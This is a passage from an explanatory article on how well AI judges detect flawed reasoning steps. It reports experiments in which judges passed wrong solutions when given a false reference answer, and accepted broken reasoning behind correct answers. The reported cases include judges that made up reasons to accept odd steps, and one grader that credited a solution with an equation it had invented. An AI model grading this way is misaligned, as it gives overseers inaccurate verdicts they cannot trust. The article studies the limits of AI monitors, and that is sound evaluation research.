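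Disagreement over labels explains some of the low scores, since the two labelling procedures agreed only about half the time. On 19 solutions where both procedures and the final label identified the same flawed step, the judges found that step 38% of the time without the answer and 63% of the time with it.

### Swapping the trusted answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, such as how obvious their errors are. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with seven of the judges, keeping each solution the same and changing only the "known correct" answer.

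In one test, judges reviewed 82 solutions with wrong answers after being told that those answers were correct. The share they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they saw no reference answer. The second gap shows that the false reference misled the judges, beyond depriving them of the true answer. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions with no reference and 19% when told the wrong answer was correct.

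The judges even abandoned correct diagnoses when shown a false reference answer that matched the solution's conclusion. In 177 cases, a judge had found the exact first error step without a reference answer. Judges passed 98 of these solutions when later shown the false answer, compared with 2 when shown the true one.

The reverse swap used 50 clean solutions and presented a wrong answer from another model as the correct one. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge placed the error in a middle step rather than in the conclusion. A few of these may be real errors that the labellers missed, but the same judges had accepted the same steps when the reference answer matched, so most of the reported errors must have come from judges looking for something to explain the mismatch.

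A judge can reasonably take agreement with the reference as evidence of sound reasoning. The prompt said the reference was correct, and in this dataset 84% of the solutions with correct answers had sound steps, compared with none of those with wrong answers. But the judge is then basing its verdict on the steps partly on the final answer, so it can't be trusted to find flawed steps behind a correct answer.

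The swapped-answer result is much firmer than the result on the 24. It depends on labels for final answers, which were rarely in dispute, and all seven judges moved in the same direction both times. The situation can also arise by accident. When the researchers went through 99 of the exam's physics questions, they found 16 official answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. (They used corrected answers in the main experiment.)

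Having the judge commit to a verdict before it sees the answer can limit the problem. When judges could then revise their verdicts, they named the exact first error step in 42% of the flawed solutions, the best result of any condition. They still used the answer mostly to check the conclusion. Of the solutions they had first passed, they flagged 94% of those with a wrong answer after seeing the correct one, but only 18% of those that had a correct answer but contained an error.

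### Solving the problem instead of checking the steps

A judge that can work out the answer for itself may be misled by a correct conclusion even without a reference answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using maths problems that the models could easily solve. They created 1,001 flawed solutions from correct ones, keeping the final answers the same. For each, they shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, deleted a premise from the question, or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument.

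Nine reasoning models graded flawed solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw. Each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems correctly. When the flawed solutions had wrong answers, each model noticed a problem in at least 97.4% of them. When the answers were correct, OpenAI's o1 noticed a problem in only 25.2%, GPT-5 in 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which did best, in 83.4%. Newer models generally did better.

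Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws behind correct answers. The gap between these two scores was much smaller than for most models. The raw scores are not directly comparable, though, because the people worked only on school-level problems, while more than half of the models' problems came from a harder collection on which models did worse.

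Another language model read the judges' chains, or summaries of them where the company hides the full text. It found that judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the result with the solution. They also often noticed something odd and then made up a reason to accept it. This behaviour largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. Its labels are only a rough guide, since they matched human labels in 74 of 100 cases.

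The researchers' main example shows how hard it can be to tell whether a judge has invented the reasoning it credits to a solution. In the problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The solution appeals to invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and gives the answer as 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with showing that the trucks plus twice the trucks make 60. According to the label, the judge invented this equation. But the solution does include the statement that 20, when doubled to represent the cars, completes the set of 60. That amounts to a check of the answer, although the text around it is nonsense. The judge therefore had some basis for its justification, but the grade was still too generous.

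The four kinds of damage also differ from the errors in the physics study. A solution with shuffled or missing steps can consist entirely of true statements. Models were worst at noticing missing steps, where people also did little better than chance. Some judges may have filled in an obvious gap themselves and seen no reason to deduct a point, although the instructions told them to look for gaps.

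To test whether the answer caused the lenient grades, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and increased the final answer by one. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed to "invalid". Verdicts changed at similar rates when they left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal representation of the answer. So the answer affects the verdict. However, the altered answer no longer matches the reasoning above it, which gives the model a legitimate new reason to reject the solution. The swapped-answer experiment avoids this problem because it leaves the solution unchanged.

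Sun and colleagues report that process reward models fail on these solutions in similar ways, even though they are trained to evaluate individual steps.

### Where detection stands in 2026

ProcessBench, a December 2024 benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, uses solutions from 12 models of that year, so even a perfect score on it would be weak evidence that a detector can catch the subtler mistakes of newer models. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four small or older models on 600 items from another benchmark, PRMBench.

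| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found, no answer given | First error found, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81% | 66% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70% | 61% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 58% | 59% |

Providing the correct answer made almost no difference. This would be expected if the conclusions on this benchmark, like those of the 24 physics solutions, rarely reveal the errors.

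A model that judges reasoning well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged more steps correctly than the other three models here, but in the physics study it flagged nearly everything and had a balanced accuracy of 0.525. The physics questions are much harder, and a judge that can't follow a derivation has little basis for telling correct work from flawed work, so it may flag both.

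The strongest judges do considerably better. Without a reference answer, Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed physics solutions and only 4% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 77% of the flawed solutions but also 18% of the clean ones. These figures combine solutions with right and wrong answers, so they probably overstate how well either model finds errors behind correct answers.

All of these judges read finished solutions. To stop a model before it acts on a false step, a judge would have to decide after each step, without seeing what follows. Yeadon and colleagues also tested judges this way, and average balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614. The judges named the exact first error step in 20% of the flawed solutions, down from 26%. False alarms also add up over many steps, so a judge that wrongly flags 4% of correct steps, independently of one another, would interrupt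 39% of flawless twelve-step solutions.
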